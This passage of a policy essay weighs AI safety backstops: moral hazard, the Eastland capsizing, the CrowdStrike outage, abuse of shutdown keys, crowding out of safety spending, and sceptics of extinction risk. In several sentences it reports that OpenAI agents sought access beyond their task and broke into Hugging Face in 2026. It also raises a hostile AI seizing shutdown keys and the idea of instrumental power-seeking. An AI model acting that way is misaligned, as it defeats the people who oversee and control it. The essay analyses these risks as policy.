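No comparable measurement seems to exist for AI companies. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a mathematical model of safety research, notes that developers could respond in this way even without rivals, but competition often makes the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes racing to how companies discount the future, the harm they do to others and the contest itself. These causes all exist without a backstop, so refusing to build one would not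 make companies careful.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which pairs of participants raced to develop an imaginary AI system and could choose a faster but unsafe method. They often chose it even when their maximum private risk was 90%, and more often when they were behind. Exposure to the consequences did not reliably make them careful, though a company's board may behave differently from participants in an experiment.

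OpenAI's reliance on a sandbox before the July break-in may be a real case of a backstop making a developer careless. But the evidence is weak, because the company could not have measured its models' full hacking ability with every safeguard on.

Regulators can limit moral hazard by refusing to accept a backstop as a reason for weaker prevention. The Board of Trade's Rule 12 made the reverse mistake by letting ships with good watertight compartments carry fewer lifeboats. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which weak safety rules can reduce safety if they apply only to companies that adapt a general-purpose AI system for particular uses, while suitable rules for both those companies and the original developer improve it. A law that made hospitals prepare for AI failures but required nothing of developers could therefore be a mistake.

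### When the backstop does the damage

The *Eastland* was a Great Lakes excursion steamer with a history of leaning dangerously. On 24 July 1915, about 2,500 people boarded it in Chicago, most of them Western Electric employees and their families going to a company picnic. While still at the dock, the ship rolled onto its side in about 20 feet of water, too fast for the crew to launch any lifeboats, and 844 people died.

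Three weeks before the *Eastland* capsized, its owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts, which weighed about 14 tons and sat high on the ship. Congress had passed a law that March requiring more lifeboats, partly in response to the *Titanic*. A Great Lakes shipping manager had warned that the extra weight could make some steamers capsize. In *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995), the transport historian George Hilton argued that the new boats made an already unstable ship capsize.

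The extra lifeboats were probably one of several causes of the *Eastland*'s capsizing, though their role is still disputed. The ship had nearly capsized in 1904, long before it carried them, and the passengers weighed more than ten times as much as the new boats and rafts. In 1935 a federal appeals court cleared the owners and blamed the engineer for failing to fill the ballast tanks properly. But the owners had added the boats to get a licence for about 2,500 people, so adding them helped make the heavy passenger load possible. A stability test after the boats were installed might have revealed the danger.

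In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company's software needed deep access to the computers to stop attackers, and that access allowed a mistake in the update to crash them. An automatic shutdown system for AI would need similar access, so engineers should test each update on a few machines first.

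People can also misuse a shutdown power deliberately. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's internet for about five days during mass protests. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A government that controls AI chips could cut off an opposition party or a foreign rival and call it an emergency. US officials may sincerely have feared a security risk when they issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but the order came in a private letter and its legal basis was uncertain.

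A company could abuse its control over a model by cutting off a critic or a competitor on the pretext of safety. Criminals who stole the shutdown keys could hold hospitals to ransom. A hostile AI system might use the keys to disable the AI systems defenders were using against it.

Requiring two people to agree would reduce these dangers but slow the response slightly. Suppose three officials hold keys. Each has a 90% chance of being able to respond within half an hour and a 5% chance of being willing to abuse the power.

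| Rule | Chance that enough officials respond in time | Chance that enough are willing to abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one official can act | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two must agree | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the officials act independently, which would not be true if one politician could dismiss all three. For powers over other people's computers, the law could also make each order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it. The danger of abuse is a serious objection to national or global off switches. It is a much weaker objection to a developer's ability to stop its own experiments, because a false alarm would mainly harm the developer.

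### Less money for prevention, and good publicity

A company that hires an emergency team may have less to spend on alignment research. Outside funding for backstops can also lead a company to spend less on safety. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, when others do more safety work, an AI company might do less itself, known as "crowding out", or develop riskier systems. If a donor paid $100 million for backstops and the company then cut its own safety budget by $60 million, total safety spending would rise by only $40 million. A donor could guard against this by requiring the company to maintain its own safety spending as a condition of the grant.

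Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), inspired by Ralph Nader's criticism of the car industry, argues that AI safety should focus on present harms, which fall most heavily on people who are already marginalised. It also looks beyond the AI model to the wider system around it.

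This criticism is fair when a budget goes entirely to refuges or plans for a global shutdown, but it is less persuasive against ordinary resilience. A benefits office that can process claims by hand can protect poor families from a faulty AI system this year as well as from a catastrophe later.

Companies may also announce backstops mainly to look responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse companies of offering "vaguely reassuring platitudes" about a danger the companies themselves call enormous. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Even the lower figure is 27 times NASA's limit for a crewed launch, which is a 1-in-270 chance of killing the volunteer crew.

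The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on whether these work in the long run. Companies that delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful rivals. A safety promise is therefore much more likely to be publicity if keeping it doesn't hurt the company's business.

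### Is the catastrophe too speculative?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argued that the AI industry had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He objected less to particular probabilities than to the assumption that the people who build AI must know best. A month earlier, the foreign affairs outlet GZERO Media had called the arguments that AI could cause extinction vague and noted that companies preparing to sell shares benefit when their products sound all-powerful.

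Another objection to the extinction argument concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Supporters of the argument often rely on this idea, but Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines its leading defences and finds that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. A system might seek some extra computing power without trying to take over the world.

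Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point, that countries also seek power yet do not usually destroy one another. But fear of retaliation partly restrains countries, and it might not restrain an AI system far more powerful than its opponents.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer little evidence for the claim in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their complaint still has some basis, because nobody has observed an AI system of the kind the book describes.

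The incidents of 2026 are evidence of a more modest danger. In July, OpenAI's agents sought access because it helped with a narrow goal, which fits the weak form of instrumental convergence. Nothing suggests that they sought power over people, and nobody died, so the incidents do not refute Thorstad.

They do answer part of Ball's objection, because not all the evidence came from AI developers. Hugging Face itself detected the July attack, and METR examined the transcripts. Breaking into a real company also did not require the agents to be better than most people at most tasks, a standard that GZERO Media says AI has not met.

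GZERO Media dismisses the risk of extinction from AI but expects serious crises. It cites Anthropic's disclosures that Iran had used Anthropic's AI to attack American ships and that military researchers had tried to use it to create biological weapons. It says AI calls for "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers". That view is a reason to reject some backstops and adopt others. Private refuges and a worldwide chip shutdown are hard to justify without a substantial risk of global catastrophe, but manual procedures at a water company would help in the crises GZERO Media expects.

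Some sceptics also rely on backstops without calling them that. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses "Checkpoints for Intervention", the argument that people will have opportunities to step in before AI becomes catastrophic. Those opportunities are useful only if someone is watching and has a way to stop the system. On 27 June, OpenAI had such an opportunity and let the run continue.

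A drill can be worth its cost even if extinction is impossible. Suppose a drill takes 50 engineers an afternoon and costs $50,000, and a serious incident costs $5 million a day. The drill then pays for itself if it has at least a 1% chance of shortening such an incident by a day.
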